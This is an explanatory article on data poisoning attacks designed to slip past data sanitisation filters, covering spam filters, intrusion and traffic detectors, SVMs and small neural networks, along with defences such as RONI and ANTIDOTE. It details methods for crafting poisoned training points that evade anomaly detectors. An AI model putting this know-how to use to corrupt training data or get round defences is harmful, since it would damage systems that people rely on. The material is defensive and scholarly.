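# Data poisoning attacks designed to pass data sanitisation filters

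## Poisoned training data and five filters against it

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds harmful examples to a machine learning model's training set, causing the trained model to make errors it would not otherwise make. A common defence is data sanitisation, in which the defender scores each example by how anomalous it looks and discards the highest scorers before training. This works when poisoned examples look different from those that no attacker controls, as they typically do according to the attack taxonomy published by NIST (2025), the US standards agency. However, they need not differ in the ways that a given filter measures. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to evade such filters, and by adding 3% poisoned data they raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% despite several common filters.

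Many systems give attackers a way to add to their training data. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) points out that opening a user account may be enough. NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount in practice but lists several documented cases. Users of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, corrupted it in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to mislead its spam classifier. The scanning service VirusTotal began misclassifying a ransomware family after someone submitted many similar samples of it through a virus-sharing platform. All three systems kept learning from new data after their release.

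Attackers also differ in the errors they want. An indiscriminate attack, which NIST calls an availability attack, aims to raise the overall error on ordinary test data. A targeted attack changes the predictions on a few chosen cases, for example the emails of one sender. In a backdoor attack, the model learns to react to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and behaves normally when the trigger is absent. Indiscriminate attacks need each poisoned point to have the largest effect, because a small share of the data has to change predictions on a large share of inputs. They are also the easiest to notice, because a large fall in accuracy shows up in routine monitoring, though perhaps only once the model is in use.

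### Linear classifiers and two text data sets

Koh and colleagues attacked linear classifiers. These take a list of numbers x describing each example, called its features, multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. The classifier predicts the sign of that sum, sign(θ·x), where θ is the list of weights. In a spam filter, +1 can stand for spam and −1 for legitimate mail.

For text, the features are often a bag of words, which has one feature for each word in the vocabulary. The feature's value is the number of times that word occurs, regardless of word order. An email that reads "free offer, free trial" has a 2 for "free", a 1 each for "offer" and "trial", and a 0 for thousands of other words.

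The measure of success is the test error, the share of examples in a separate test set that the classifier gets wrong. Training does not minimise this share directly, because it moves in jumps and is hard to optimise. A support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss instead:

ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y θ·x)

Here y is the correct label, +1 or −1. The product y θ·x, called the margin, is positive when the prediction is right. The loss is zero once the margin reaches 1, and below that it grows in a straight line without any upper limit. The SVM picks the weights θ that minimise

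(λ/2)‖θ‖² + the average hinge loss over the training set.

The first term is regularisation, a penalty on large weights that limits the influence of any single example, and λ sets its strength. Because the loss has no upper limit, an attacker can add a point far on the wrong side of the boundary that produces a very large loss, and training may change the weights greatly to reduce it. Steinhardt and colleagues note that, without a filter, even one poisoned point can in some cases change the model arbitrarily.

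Most of the evidence comes from two text collections. The first combines the legitimate mail of particular users at the energy company Enron with fresh spam, and is taken from *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes*, a 2006 paper by Metsis, Androutsopoulos and Paliouras. Koh and colleagues used a version with 4,137 training emails, 1,035 test emails and, by their count, 5,116 features. Steinhardt and colleagues also trained on 4,137 Enron emails, but report 5,166 distinct words and say 30% of the emails are spam. An SVM trained on the clean data alone misclassifies about 3% of the test emails, or roughly 30.

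The second is Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, which contains strongly positive and strongly negative film reviews from IMDB, 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. Its documentation, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, describes an even split between the two labels and a limit of 30 reviews per film, since reviews of the same film tend to have correlated ratings. The dataset has 89,527 features, which makes it a much larger problem than Enron. It is also harder, with a clean error of about 12% for an SVM. Both datasets have more features than training examples, and IMDB has more than three times as many.

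### What the attacker and the defender know

Under the threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker can see and do), the attacker adds εn poisoned points to n clean ones, where ε is the poisoning fraction, and chooses both their features and their labels. At ε = 3%, that means 124 emails for Enron and 750 reviews for IMDB. The poisoned points must be valid inputs, so word counts must be non-negative whole numbers. The attacker cannot change or delete the clean points. Steinhardt and colleagues justify this restriction on the grounds that real systems constantly take in new reviews, feedback and claims, whereas altering stored records would first require a break-in.

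An attacker who controls the labels can submit an ordinary business email marked as spam. In other settings, the attacker controls only the features because someone else assigns the labels. For example, antivirus software labels the files that people upload.

The attacker in this model also knows the clean training data, the test set, the training algorithm and the filters. Few real attackers would know all of this, but the model assumes it because of an old security principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy, and because a determined attacker can often work out the details of a system anyway. The defender sees the clean and poisoned points mixed together, without knowing which are which, and does not know the test set. The attacker wants the final model to have a high test error, while the defender wants to keep it low.

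### Sanitisation in four steps

Koh and colleagues describe the defender's work as a fixed procedure, which is the same for every filter:

1. Fit the anomaly detector on the whole mixture. For some filters this means computing two averages, for others training a model.
2. Give every point a score s(x, y), and set a threshold τ_y for each class y so that a chosen share of the class lies above it. In their experiments the share is 5%.
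3. Discard every point whose score reaches the threshold.
4. Train the SVM on the points that remain.

A filter's feasible set, F = {(x, y) : s(x, y) < τ_y}, contains every possible point that the filter would keep, including emails that nobody has written yet. The attacker needs poisoned points that lie in F, because the filter removes any others before the SVM is trained.

The 5% rule discards 5% of each class even when no attacker is present, and it can also remove too little when there is one. Enron has about 1,240 spam emails for training. If an attacker labels all 124 poisoned points as spam, that class grows to about 1,365, and the rule removes 68 of them. Even a filter that ranked every poisoned email as more suspicious than every honest one would therefore leave 56 poisoned emails in place.

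### The five filters on ten points

Each of the five filters uses a different score, and ten points in a plane are enough to show the differences. The clean positive points are (2, 1), (2, −1), (4, 1) and (4, −1), and the clean negative points are their mirror images (−2, 1), (−2, −1), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1). An attacker adds two points, both labelled +1. Point A = (3, 6) lies far above the rest of its class, and point B = (−3, 0) lies in the middle of the negative class. With these two points included, the average of the positive class is μ₊ = (2, 1) and the average of the negative class is μ₋ = (−3, 0).

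The L2 filter measures the straight-line distance from a point to the average of its class:

s(x, y) = ‖x − μ_y‖₂

Its feasible set is a ball around each class average, which is why Steinhardt and colleagues call it the sphere defence. A differs from μ₊ by (1, 5) and B by (−5, −1), so each scores √26, or 5.10. The highest-scoring clean positive point, (4, −1), scores 2.83.

The L2 filter treats all directions alike. In a space with thousands of features, most of which have little to do with the label, that may be wasteful. The slab filter, which Steinhardt and colleagues introduced, looks only along the line that joins the two class averages:

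s(x, y) = |(μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y)|

The feasible set for each class is the band between two parallel planes. In the example, μ₊ − μ₋ = (5, 1). B scores 26, while A scores 10, the same as the clean point (4, 1). A's height above its class adds little to its score because the line between the class averages is nearly horizontal.

For the loss filter, the defender first trains a model θ_D on the entire mixture and then scores each point by how badly the model fits it:

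s(x, y) = max(0, 1 − y θ_D·x)

Like the slab filter, this one depends on a single direction, but here the direction comes from training. If we leave out regularisation to keep the numbers round, the weights that minimise the average hinge loss on the ten points are θ_D = (0.5, 0). They give B a margin of −1.5 and so a loss of 2.5. Every other point, including A, has a margin of at least 1 and so a loss of zero.

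The SVD filter takes its name from the singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the few directions along which a data set extends furthest. The assumption is that clean data lies close to those directions and that poisoned data sticks out from them. If the columns of the matrix V are the leading directions, the score is the length of whatever part of x they cannot reproduce:

s(x, y) = ‖x − VVᵀx‖₂

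Koh and colleagues keep the fewest directions that leave less than 5% of the data's total squared length unexplained. Two directions would reproduce every point in a plane, so the example keeps one, (0.96, 0.29). A lies 4.87 from the line along this direction and B lies 0.87 from it, while the farthest clean point is 2.12 away.

Finally, the k-NN filter scores a point by its isolation:

s(x, y) = the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour in the mixture

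Koh and colleagues set k = 5, but k = 2 is more sensible with only ten points. Measured on the features alone, A then scores 5.10, B scores 1.41 and every clean point scores 2. The feasible set here is made up of regions around existing points, unlike the balls, bands and half-planes of the other filters.

| Filter | Highest clean positive | A = (3, 6) | B = (−3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 2.83 | 5.10 | 5.10 |
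| Slab | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| Loss | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| SVD, one direction | 2.12 | 4.87 | 0.87 |
| k-NN, k = 2 | 2 | 5.10 | 1.41 |

The scores are on different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The L2 filter ranks both poisoned points above all the clean ones in their class. The slab and loss filters flag B, which has the wrong label for its position, but not A. The SVD and k-NN filters flag A but not B, because neither score uses the label and B's features are ordinary for a negative point. An attacker who knew which filter the defender had chosen could pick the point accordingly, but one who does not know has to get past all five, which is the harder task that Koh and colleagues took on.

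### How poisoned points move the detector

The scores in the table come from a detector fitted to data that included the poisoned points A and B, which pulled its estimate of normal data towards themselves. If the defender could have computed the averages from the eight clean points alone, A and B would each have an L2 score of 6, more than four times the clean positives' 1.41. On the mixture, their scores are less than twice those of the clean positives. B's slab score also falls from 6 times the highest clean positive score to 2.6 times, and A's SVD score falls from 6 times the clean maximum to 2.3 times.

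Steinhardt and colleagues distinguish fixed defences, whose feasible set does not depend on the poisoned data, from data-dependent ones. A fixed defence might accept only documents made up of words from an approved list. A filter that used the true class averages would also be fixed, but no defender knows those averages, so it serves only as a benchmark. If a defender fits the filter on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, the attacker can target the filter as well as the model. In an experiment on images of handwritten 1s and 7s, with a poisoning fraction of 30%, Steinhardt and colleagues placed nearly all the poison at one spot. This shifted the average of one class and rotated the slab, so the feasible set came to include that spot even though it lay far beyond the average of the opposite class.

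At a poisoning fraction of 3%, the danger depends on the filter. Koh and colleagues divide the filters into two groups informally, without a theorem to support the division. They consider the k-NN, SVD and loss filters sensitive to a handful of points, and the L2 and slab filters less sensitive because they use averages that a handful of points can barely move.

Points placed together can make one another look normal. Adding two more copies of A to the example gives each copy two neighbours at distance zero, which lowers its k-NN score from 5.10 to 0. It also rotates the leading direction of the SVD filter to 45 degrees, so that A scores 2.12, less than the honest point (4, −1) at 3.54. The loss filter has a similar weakness, since fitting several points in one place reduces a model's training loss more than fitting a single stray one.

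A's L2 score also falls, from 5.10 to 3.82, but here the cause is the small size of the example, which has four poisoned points and four clean ones in the positive class. In real data sets, poisoned points make up a much smaller share of a class. If all 124 poisoned Enron emails carry the spam label, they make up 9% of that class and can move its average by no more than 9% of their mean distance from it. For IMDB, with 12,500 clean reviews in each class, the figure is below 6%. The L2 filter also limits that distance by discarding points that are too far out. Against the L2 and slab filters, an attacker at this scale therefore gains little from trying to move the detector and has to look for damaging points inside a feasible set that is almost the same as it would be with clean data alone.

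## 2008 to 2010: a poisoned spam filter and the first data cleaning

Poisoning became a practical problem in security software that learned from traffic anyone could send. In 2006, Chung and Mok attacked Autograph, a program that observed network traffic and wrote rules to block computer worms. Their machine first behaved suspiciously so that Autograph would learn from its traffic, then sent traffic resembling legitimate requests. Autograph then wrote rules that blocked legitimate users. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues applied a similar idea to SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads.

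The attack requires only that some of the attacker's emails end up in the training set, which happens easily if the user retrains the filter every week on all incoming mail. The attacker writes the body of each email but not its headers, and the email enters training with the label "spam". Since that label is correct, checking every label does not stop the attack.

### How SpamBayes scores words

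SpamBayes works from counts instead of the trained weights of an SVM. For each word w it computes

P(w) = r_S(w) / (r_S(w) + r_H(w))

Here r_S(w) is the share of the spam emails in the training set that contain w, and r_H(w) is the same share for the legitimate emails. When the set is half spam, P(w) is simply the share of the emails containing w that are spam. A word seen only once or twice would get an extreme score this way, so SpamBayes pulls the value towards a starting guess x:

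f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (s + N(w))

N(w) is the number of training emails containing w, and s is the weight given to the guess, measured in emails. To classify a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of the message's words with scores furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6, and combines their scores into a message score from 0 to 1. By default, a message scoring up to 0.15 counts as legitimate and one above 0.9 as spam. Anything in between is labelled "unsure", which Nelson and colleagues consider nearly as bad as "spam" for legitimate mail, because the user has to go looking for it.

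Suppose the training set holds 5,000 legitimate emails and 5,000 spam emails, with x = 0.5 and s = 1. A word that occurs in ten legitimate emails and no spam has a score of 0.05. If an attacker sends 101 spam emails containing that word, its score rises to 0.90. The same attack on a common word, found in 1,000 legitimate emails and 100 spam emails, raises its score only from 0.09 to 0.16. Rare words are therefore the easiest to corrupt, although each is less likely to appear in the victim's future mail.

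Adding a word to an attack email does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score generally raises the score of every message that contains that word. The best attack email would therefore contain every possible word, which Nelson and colleagues approximated with a dictionary.

### One percent of the training mail

They tested the attack on a public collection of 92,189 emails based on the Enron corpus, using training sets of 10,000 emails, half of them spam. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the total, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail when each attack email contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups. Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), gives figures for other word lists. An English dictionary of 98,568 words led to an error of 18%, and the 25,000 most frequent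 Usenet words were slightly more effective, at 19%, because they include slang and misspellings used in emails. A simulated attack with every possible word reached 96%.

The dictionary emails were conspicuously long. At a poisoning fraction of 2%, they contained seven times as many words as all the other training mail put together. A limit on length would catch them, but Nelson argues that an attacker could split the dictionary across more, shorter emails and do similar harm.

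An attacker who wants to block one particular email needs far fewer words. A company bidding for a contract could send the customer spam containing the names of its competitors and their products, so that the filter hides their bids. In Nelson's tests on inboxes of about 1,000 emails, with 1% of the emails poisoned, SpamBayes misclassified 94% of the targeted emails when the attacker knew half of their words.

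It is less clear whether anyone did this in practice. Nelson reproduces several emails that his colleagues received between 2006 and 2010, most of them strings of rare words with no advertising, and considers them possible attacks. But he had not seen enough such emails to poison a large commercial filter.

### Testing each email for harm

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which directly measures how much an email harms the filter. The defender draws a small training set and a separate quiz set from existing mail, then trains the filter twice, with and without the suspect email. If the filter does substantially worse on the quiz set when trained with the email, the defender rejects the email. RONI needs some mail that the attacker has not corrupted, as do several later defences.

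The first test used training sets of 20 emails and quiz sets of 50, and the researchers averaged the results over five draws. Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter recognised correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these values caught all the attack emails and no others. When the paper came out, Justin Mason suggested on the SpamBayes mailing list that it might be worth implementing RONI. Van Gasse (2008) replied in the thread *interesting paper* that he already did something like it by intuition when training his filter by hand.

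For his thesis, Nelson ran a larger test, with 100 emails in each training and quiz set. RONI again removed every dictionary email, and under the Usenet attack the share of legitimate mail that SpamBayes recognised rose from 47% to 95%. RONI also rejected about 3% of harmless mail. Without an attack, these rejections lowered accuracy on legitimate mail by two or three percentage points but raised it on spam from 80% to 87%. Nelson also warns that the defender has to train several filters for each incoming email, and that RONI may reject the first examples of a new kind of spam.

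RONI did much worse against attacks on a single email. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target, RONI removed only a quarter of the attack emails, and SpamBayes still misclassified 79% of the targets. Such an attack affects how the filter classifies an email that has not yet arrived, and the quiz set may contain nothing like that email.

Judging emails one at a time can also miss a group of emails that is harmful only in combination. For example, suppose a training set has 50 legitimate and 50 spam emails, with x and s as before. A legitimate quiz email has ten informative words, each of which occurs in one legitimate training email and no spam. Each word scores 0.25, and the message scores 0.06, well inside the legitimate range. A single attack email containing all ten words raises each word's score to 0.50, and SpamBayes leaves out words with that score. With no words left to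 count, the message scores 0.5 and is classified as "unsure", which RONI counts as an error.

If the attacker spreads the ten words over ten emails, one word in each, any one of these emails tested without the other nine leaves the message score at 0.06. RONI therefore detects no harm, and the defender accepts all ten. Once SpamBayes trains on all ten, every word scores 0.47 and the message is "unsure" again. With only seven of the emails in the training set, the message would still have passed, with a score of 0.14. Nelson's tests, which had a perfect detection rate, did not cover this case because each attack email in them contained an entire dictionary.

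### Cleaning by time slices

Another group, at Columbia University, was working on intrusion detectors, which learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. Nobody can label millions of packets by hand, so these detectors learn from raw traffic, and any attack in that traffic becomes part of what they treat as normal. In 2007, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues published a workshop paper titled *Data Sanitization*, the term for removing such data. They published a fuller version, *Casting out Demons*, in 2008.

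Their method divides the training traffic into slices of about three hours and trains a separate detector, or micro-model, on each. Every micro-model then classifies each packet as normal or abnormal. The defender removes any packet whose share of "abnormal" votes exceeds a threshold V, then trains the final detector on the rest.

The method assumes that each attack is brief. A worm, for example, spreads quickly, and then administrators patch or disconnect the infected machines. Its packets therefore corrupt only a few micro-models, and the rest vote against them. With V = 0.35 and equal votes, the method removes an attack if fewer than 65% of the micro-models accept it.

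Cretu and colleagues tested this on 500 hours of traffic from three web hosts, using the first 300 hours for the micro-models. On one host, the detector Anagram found none of the 99 attack packets in the test data when trained on raw traffic, and all of them when trained on sanitised traffic. Its false alarms rose only from 0.07% to 0.10% of packets. On the same host, the detection rate of a second detector, Payl, rose from 0% to 77%, but its false alarms increased more than Anagram's, from 0.8% to 6.6%.

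The researchers also violated their own assumption by placing one attack packet in every slice and in the data to be cleaned. Anagram's detection rate then fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, depending on the host. They proposed that different sites share their models of abnormal traffic, since poisoning all the sites over the same period would take an attacker a lot of effort. When one host was poisoned and the other two were not, sharing restored detection to 100%. A single spam filter or review site has no other sites to share models with, though, and someone who adds a few poisoned emails every day would not create a suspicious burst that the vote could detect.

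### Slow poisoning of a principal components detector

The closest predecessor of the SVD filter is a detector for backbone networks, the high-capacity links that carry traffic between cities. It detects denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few directions account for most of its variation. The detector finds these directions with principal component analysis (PCA) and raises an alarm when a measurement lies too far from the space they span. This distance is the same as the SVD filter's score, except that the detector subtracts the average from the data first and squares the distance.

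PCA chooses the directions in which the data varies most, so an attacker can change them by adding variation. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues had an attacker send irregular extra traffic, called chaff, along the route of a planned flood during the week before it. When the detector retrains on that week's data, its leading directions turn towards the route, so the flood later looks close to normal. The attacker does best by adding chaff when traffic on the link is already above average, because this increases the variation most.

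On data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 nodes, the detector originally missed 4% of floods. Chaff that increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 10% raised the miss rate to 24%. Giving the detector more directions did not help.

An attacker can do better by poisoning the detector gradually. In what Rubinstein and colleagues call a Boiling Frog attack, the amount of chaff starts small and grows each week. With growth of 5% a week, the chance of evading detection reached 50% after three weeks. Nelson describes a version in which the defender also sanitises the data, discarding everything the current detector flags before training the next one. The chaff then has to pass the same detector it is corrupting. Each week's accepted chaff shifts the detector a little, so somewhat more chaff can pass the following week. This attack was already designed to pass data sanitisation,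 although its purpose was to hide one later attack rather than to raise the error on ordinary data.

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) responded with a more robust detector of the same kind. It replaces the variance with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the readings from their median. For the readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the variance is 2 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If the last reading becomes 100, the variance rises to 1,311 but the median absolute deviation stays at 1. ANTIDOTE looks for the directions with the largest spread by this measure, so a few extreme readings cannot turn them far. It also sets its alarm threshold using a distribution that allows for more large deviations than the usual bell curve.

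According to Nelson's thesis, the two detectors performed about equally well on clean data. With 10% chaff, the original detector became much worse at separating floods from normal traffic, while ANTIDOTE became only slightly worse and gave robust protection on nearly all of the network's 144 routes. With moderate amounts of chaff, the original detector was close to random guessing. But medians protect a detector this way only while the altered readings are a minority, and they help most when those readings are extreme.

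The designers of defences in these years assumed that harmful data would stand out, either as individual examples, like a dictionary email or an extreme traffic reading, or by when it appeared, like a worm outbreak. They knew that attackers might adapt. Nelson and colleagues wrote in 2008 that their attack emails could be adjusted to evade checks on length or word distribution, but chose to "avoid pursuing this arms race here".

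## 2012 to 2018: attacks found by gradient, and filters that caught them

Nelson and colleagues could work out the best attack on SpamBayes from its scoring formula, because each word's score depends on a few counts. This approach doesn't work for an SVM, because each of its weights depends on all the training points together. From 2012, researchers therefore used optimisation to search for harmful points. These points did much more damage than simple mislabelling, but in 2018 two groups showed that ordinary outlier detectors could identify them.

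### A problem inside a problem

Let D_c be the clean data and D_p the poisoned points. The attacker's task is to

maximise L_test(θ̂) over the choice of D_p,

where θ̂ is the θ that minimises R(θ; D_c ∪ D_p).

L_test is the average loss on the test data, and R is the defender's training objective, including any regularisation. This is a bilevel problem, meaning that its objective depends on the solution to a second optimisation problem, here the training of the model. The loss is a proxy for the error, as it is in training. In most of the experiments below, the attacker used a separate validation set instead of the test set.

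As Koh and colleagues point out, the poisoned points affect the test loss, L_test, only through the trained parameters. An attacker therefore has to train a model on a candidate point to find out its effect, and trial and error soon becomes too slow. In the Enron data, trying one small change to each feature of a single poisoned email would take 5,116 training runs, just to find the direction of the next step.

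The test loss can also have many separate peaks as the point's position varies, even when training has a single best solution. Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all large ones in a reasonable time. The attacks of this period therefore used gradient ascent, which leads to a good position but not necessarily the best one. The attacker picks a starting point, computes the direction in which the test loss rises fastest, moves the point a little in that direction, retrains the model and repeats.

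### Deriving the gradient

Suppose the attacker controls the features x of one poisoned point and keeps its label fixed. At the trained parameters, the training objective is at its lowest, so its slope with respect to θ is zero:

∇_θ R(θ̂, x) = 0

The defender retrains after every change, so this remains true wherever the attacker moves x. The left-hand side therefore cannot change as x changes. It depends on x both directly and through θ̂, and the two effects have to cancel:

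H · (dθ̂/dx) + M = 0

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R with respect to θ, and M is the mixed derivative, taken once with respect to θ and once with respect to x. Solving for dθ̂/dx and applying the chain rule gives the gradient that the attacker needs:

dL_test/dx = −(∇_θ L_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ M

This technique, implicit differentiation, gives the derivative of the trained parameters without a formula for the parameters themselves. M measures how much the slope of the training objective changes when the poisoned point moves. H⁻¹ converts that change in slope into a movement of the parameters. The parameters move little in directions where the other training points constrain them tightly, because the objective curves steeply there, and move a lot where the constraint is weak. The first factor, ∇_θ L_test, is the effect of each parameter on the test loss. The minus sign appears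 because the parameters move to cancel the change in slope.

A model with one parameter illustrates the formula. The model predicts y = θx, and training minimises the sum of the losses ½(θx − y)². The clean data has 50 points at (1, 1) and 50 at (−1, −1), so Σx² and Σxy are both 100, and the best θ is 100/100 = 1. The attacker adds the point (2, −1), which lowers the best θ to (100 − 2)/(100 + 4), or about 0.942.

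To find which way to move the point, the attacker needs the Hessian, Σx² = 104, and the mixed derivative, 2θx − y = 4.77. The trained θ therefore changes at a rate of −4.77/104, or −0.046 per unit of x. Retraining with the point at (2.1, −1) gives θ = 97.9/104.41 = 0.9377, a fall of 0.0047, close to the predicted 0.0046. For a test point at (1, 1), the slope of the test loss with respect to θ is θ − 1 = −0.058. Multiplying the two rates gives about +0.003, so moving the poisoned point to the right increases the test loss.

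If the attacker keeps following the gradient, the point moves further and further from the clean data:

| Position x of the poisoned point | θ after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.16 |

### The link to influence functions

Statisticians developed most of this mathematics in the 1970s and 1980s to find out which observations a fitted model depends on. Their tool, the influence function, gives the rate at which the parameters change as one point z gains weight in the training data:

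−H⁻¹ ∇_θ ℓ(θ̂; z)

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the influence function to modern machine learning. In the example, the loss of the point (2, −1) has a slope of 6 at θ = 1, and the clean data has a Hessian of 100, so the influence function predicts that adding the point will change θ by −0.06. This is close to the true change of −0.058. The attack gradient has the same form, but replaces the slope with the rate at which the slope changes as the point moves.

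Such estimates are accurate only for small changes. For ten copies of (2, −1), the predicted fall is 0.60, but the fall after retraining is only 0.43. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds second-order terms, which brought the estimates for groups of points closer to the true values in linear models. Gradient attacks largely avoid the problem by taking small steps and retraining after each one.

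### From support vector machines to neural networks

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov were the first to attack SVMs this way, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). The hinge loss has a corner where the margin equals 1, so it has no second derivative there and the derivation above does not apply directly. They instead used the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the equations and inequalities that the solution of a constrained optimisation must satisfy. For an SVM, these conditions divide the training points into those beyond the margin, those exactly on it and those that violate it. While every point stays in its group, the trained SVM changes smoothly as the poisoned point moves, so the gradient can be computed. The attack therefore moves the poisoned point in many very small steps.

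The attacker starts by copying a clean point and giving it the wrong label, then moves it along the gradient until the loss stops rising. Biggio and colleagues tested this on pairs of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset, with 100 training images per test. In their example runs, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The results varied a lot between runs, partly because the training sets were so small. They also had to confine the poisoned point to a box, because with a linear SVM the loss kept growing as the point moved outwards. In a two-dimensional test, the point ended up in a corner of the box.

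Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, turned this into a general method. They replace the inner training problem with its KKT conditions, which leaves a single constrained optimisation problem, and then compute the gradient by implicit differentiation. The method works for any model whose training problem is convex and sufficiently smooth. They applied it to SVMs, logistic regression and linear regression. Koh and colleagues later built on these techniques in an improved influence attack and a KKT attack that starts from decoy parameters, which are the parameters of a bad model the attacker chooses in advance.

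The attacker in Mei and Zhu's experiments alters existing data instead of adding points, and wants the trained model to match a specific target. The attacker minimises the sum of the model's distance from that target and the effort, which measures how much the data has changed. In one experiment, the attacker tried to make a spam filter ignore the word "credit". The data was Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails described by the frequencies of certain words and characters. The attack succeeded with an effort of 232, compared with 390 for setting the word's frequency to zero in every email.

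The definition of effort also affects how visible an attack is. Mei and Zhu altered a century of records of how many days a year Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen, to hide the warming trend. The best attack adjusted every year's record when effort was the sum of the squared changes, but only the final record when it was the sum of the absolute changes. That single change was large, and an analyst could easily spot it.

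Koh and Liang extended the approach to images and a neural network. They took Inception, a large image classifier, and retrained only its top layer to tell dogs from fish, using 1,800 training images. The model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of these 591, they tried to make the model misclassify the image by making invisible changes to training images. Altering one training image was enough for 57% of the test images, two for 77%, and ten for all but one. These were targeted attacks, each with its own poisoned training set, so they do not show that one altered image can raise the overall error by much.

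The altered images looked normal, and in pixels each had moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. But in the features that the network's top layer receives, each had moved by about as much as that average distance. Koh and Liang therefore suggest that a defender might detect the attack by examining the features instead of the pixels.

Computing the gradient takes a lot of memory and time for large models. With p parameters, H has p² entries, and the number of operations needed to invert it grows with p³. For a linear classifier on the IMDB reviews, with 89,527 features, H would have about 8 billion entries. Attackers can avoid storing H by solving H·v = ∇_θ L_test for v with a method that only needs products of H with vectors. They can approximate each product from the difference between two gradients.

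Even then, the derivation assumes that training has reached a point where the slope is exactly zero, and neural networks usually stop training well before that. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, avoided this assumption. They treat training as a fixed number of small updates, each of which depends on the poisoned point, and apply the chain rule backwards from the last update to the first. Storing the parameters after every update would take too much memory, so the algorithm recovers them by undoing the updates one at a time.

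On Spambase, with 100 clean training emails, this attack raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data. The error of a small neural network reached 25%. Poisoned points designed against one linear classifier did about as much damage to the other, so the attacker does not always need to know which classifier the defender uses.

With ten poisoned images among 1,000 clean ones, the attack only slightly raised the error of a larger digit-recognition network, which had more than 450,000 parameters. The same number of poisoned images, designed against logistic regression, raised that model's error from 2% to 4.3%. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe this as a proof of concept and did not test deep networks further.

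### Two tests of outlier detection

None of these experiments included a filter. In February 2018, two groups reported what happened when they added one.

Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, examined a gradient attack on the lasso, a linear model whose regularisation sets many weights to zero. They used three data sets: Spambase, credit applications and the voting records of members of the US Congress. For each, they generated two poisoned points, mixed them with 40 legitimate ones and scored all 42 with four outlier detectors. Three of the detectors, including one that measured only the distance to the nearest legitimate point, gave the poisoned points the highest scores on all three data sets.

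Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, measured how much filtering reduces the damage from poisoning. The defender in their experiments has some trusted data that no attacker has touched. The defender trains a separate anomaly detector for each class on this data, then discards any new point that scores as more anomalous than almost all the trusted ones.

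The Spambase experiment used 200 training emails and 200 trusted ones. Adding 20% poisoned points raised the error from 11.2% to 19.5%, and the five detectors tested reduced it to between 11.1% and 13.7%. The attack did more harm to a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, raising its error from 3.7% to 39.1%. The detectors reduced this to between 7% and 16%, so even the best left the error at nearly twice its original level. The weakest detector estimates how densely packed the data is around each point, which is difficult with 784 features and few examples.

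One detector from Paudice and colleagues is the k-NN filter with k = 5, except that it measures distances only to trusted points, so poisoned points placed close together cannot make one another look normal. They acknowledge that an attacker who could corrupt the trusted data could poison the detector too. Their trusted sets were as large as their training sets, so a defender could simply train the classifier on the trusted data. The experiments did not compare this option with filtering.

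### Wrong labels on ordinary points

A label-flip attack changes the labels of training points but keeps their real features, which limits the damage. In the one-parameter example, adding an ordinary point with the wrong label, (1, −1), lowers θ only to 0.98, and adding 20 of them lowers it to 0.67. Adding a single point at x = 10 lowers it to 0.45.

The damage depends heavily on which labels the attacker flips. The main study of this is *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, which Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) carried out in the mid-2010s and posted online much later. Finding the worst set of flips is NP-hard, so they developed four approximate methods and tested them on five data sets, with 500 training points from each. With 20% of the labels flipped, these methods raised the error to nearly 50%, which is no better than guessing. Random flips, and flips of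 the points nearest to or farthest from the boundary, barely reached 30%. However, 20% is a very large share of the data, and the defender had no filter.

A loss filter should catch many of the most harmful label flips on a linear model, provided that the model used for scoring still resembles the clean one. A correctly classified point with margin m has a hinge loss of 1 + m once its label is flipped, so a filter that discards the points with the highest losses would first remove flipped points far from the boundary. Xiao and colleagues found that flipping such points worked rather well against linear SVMs.

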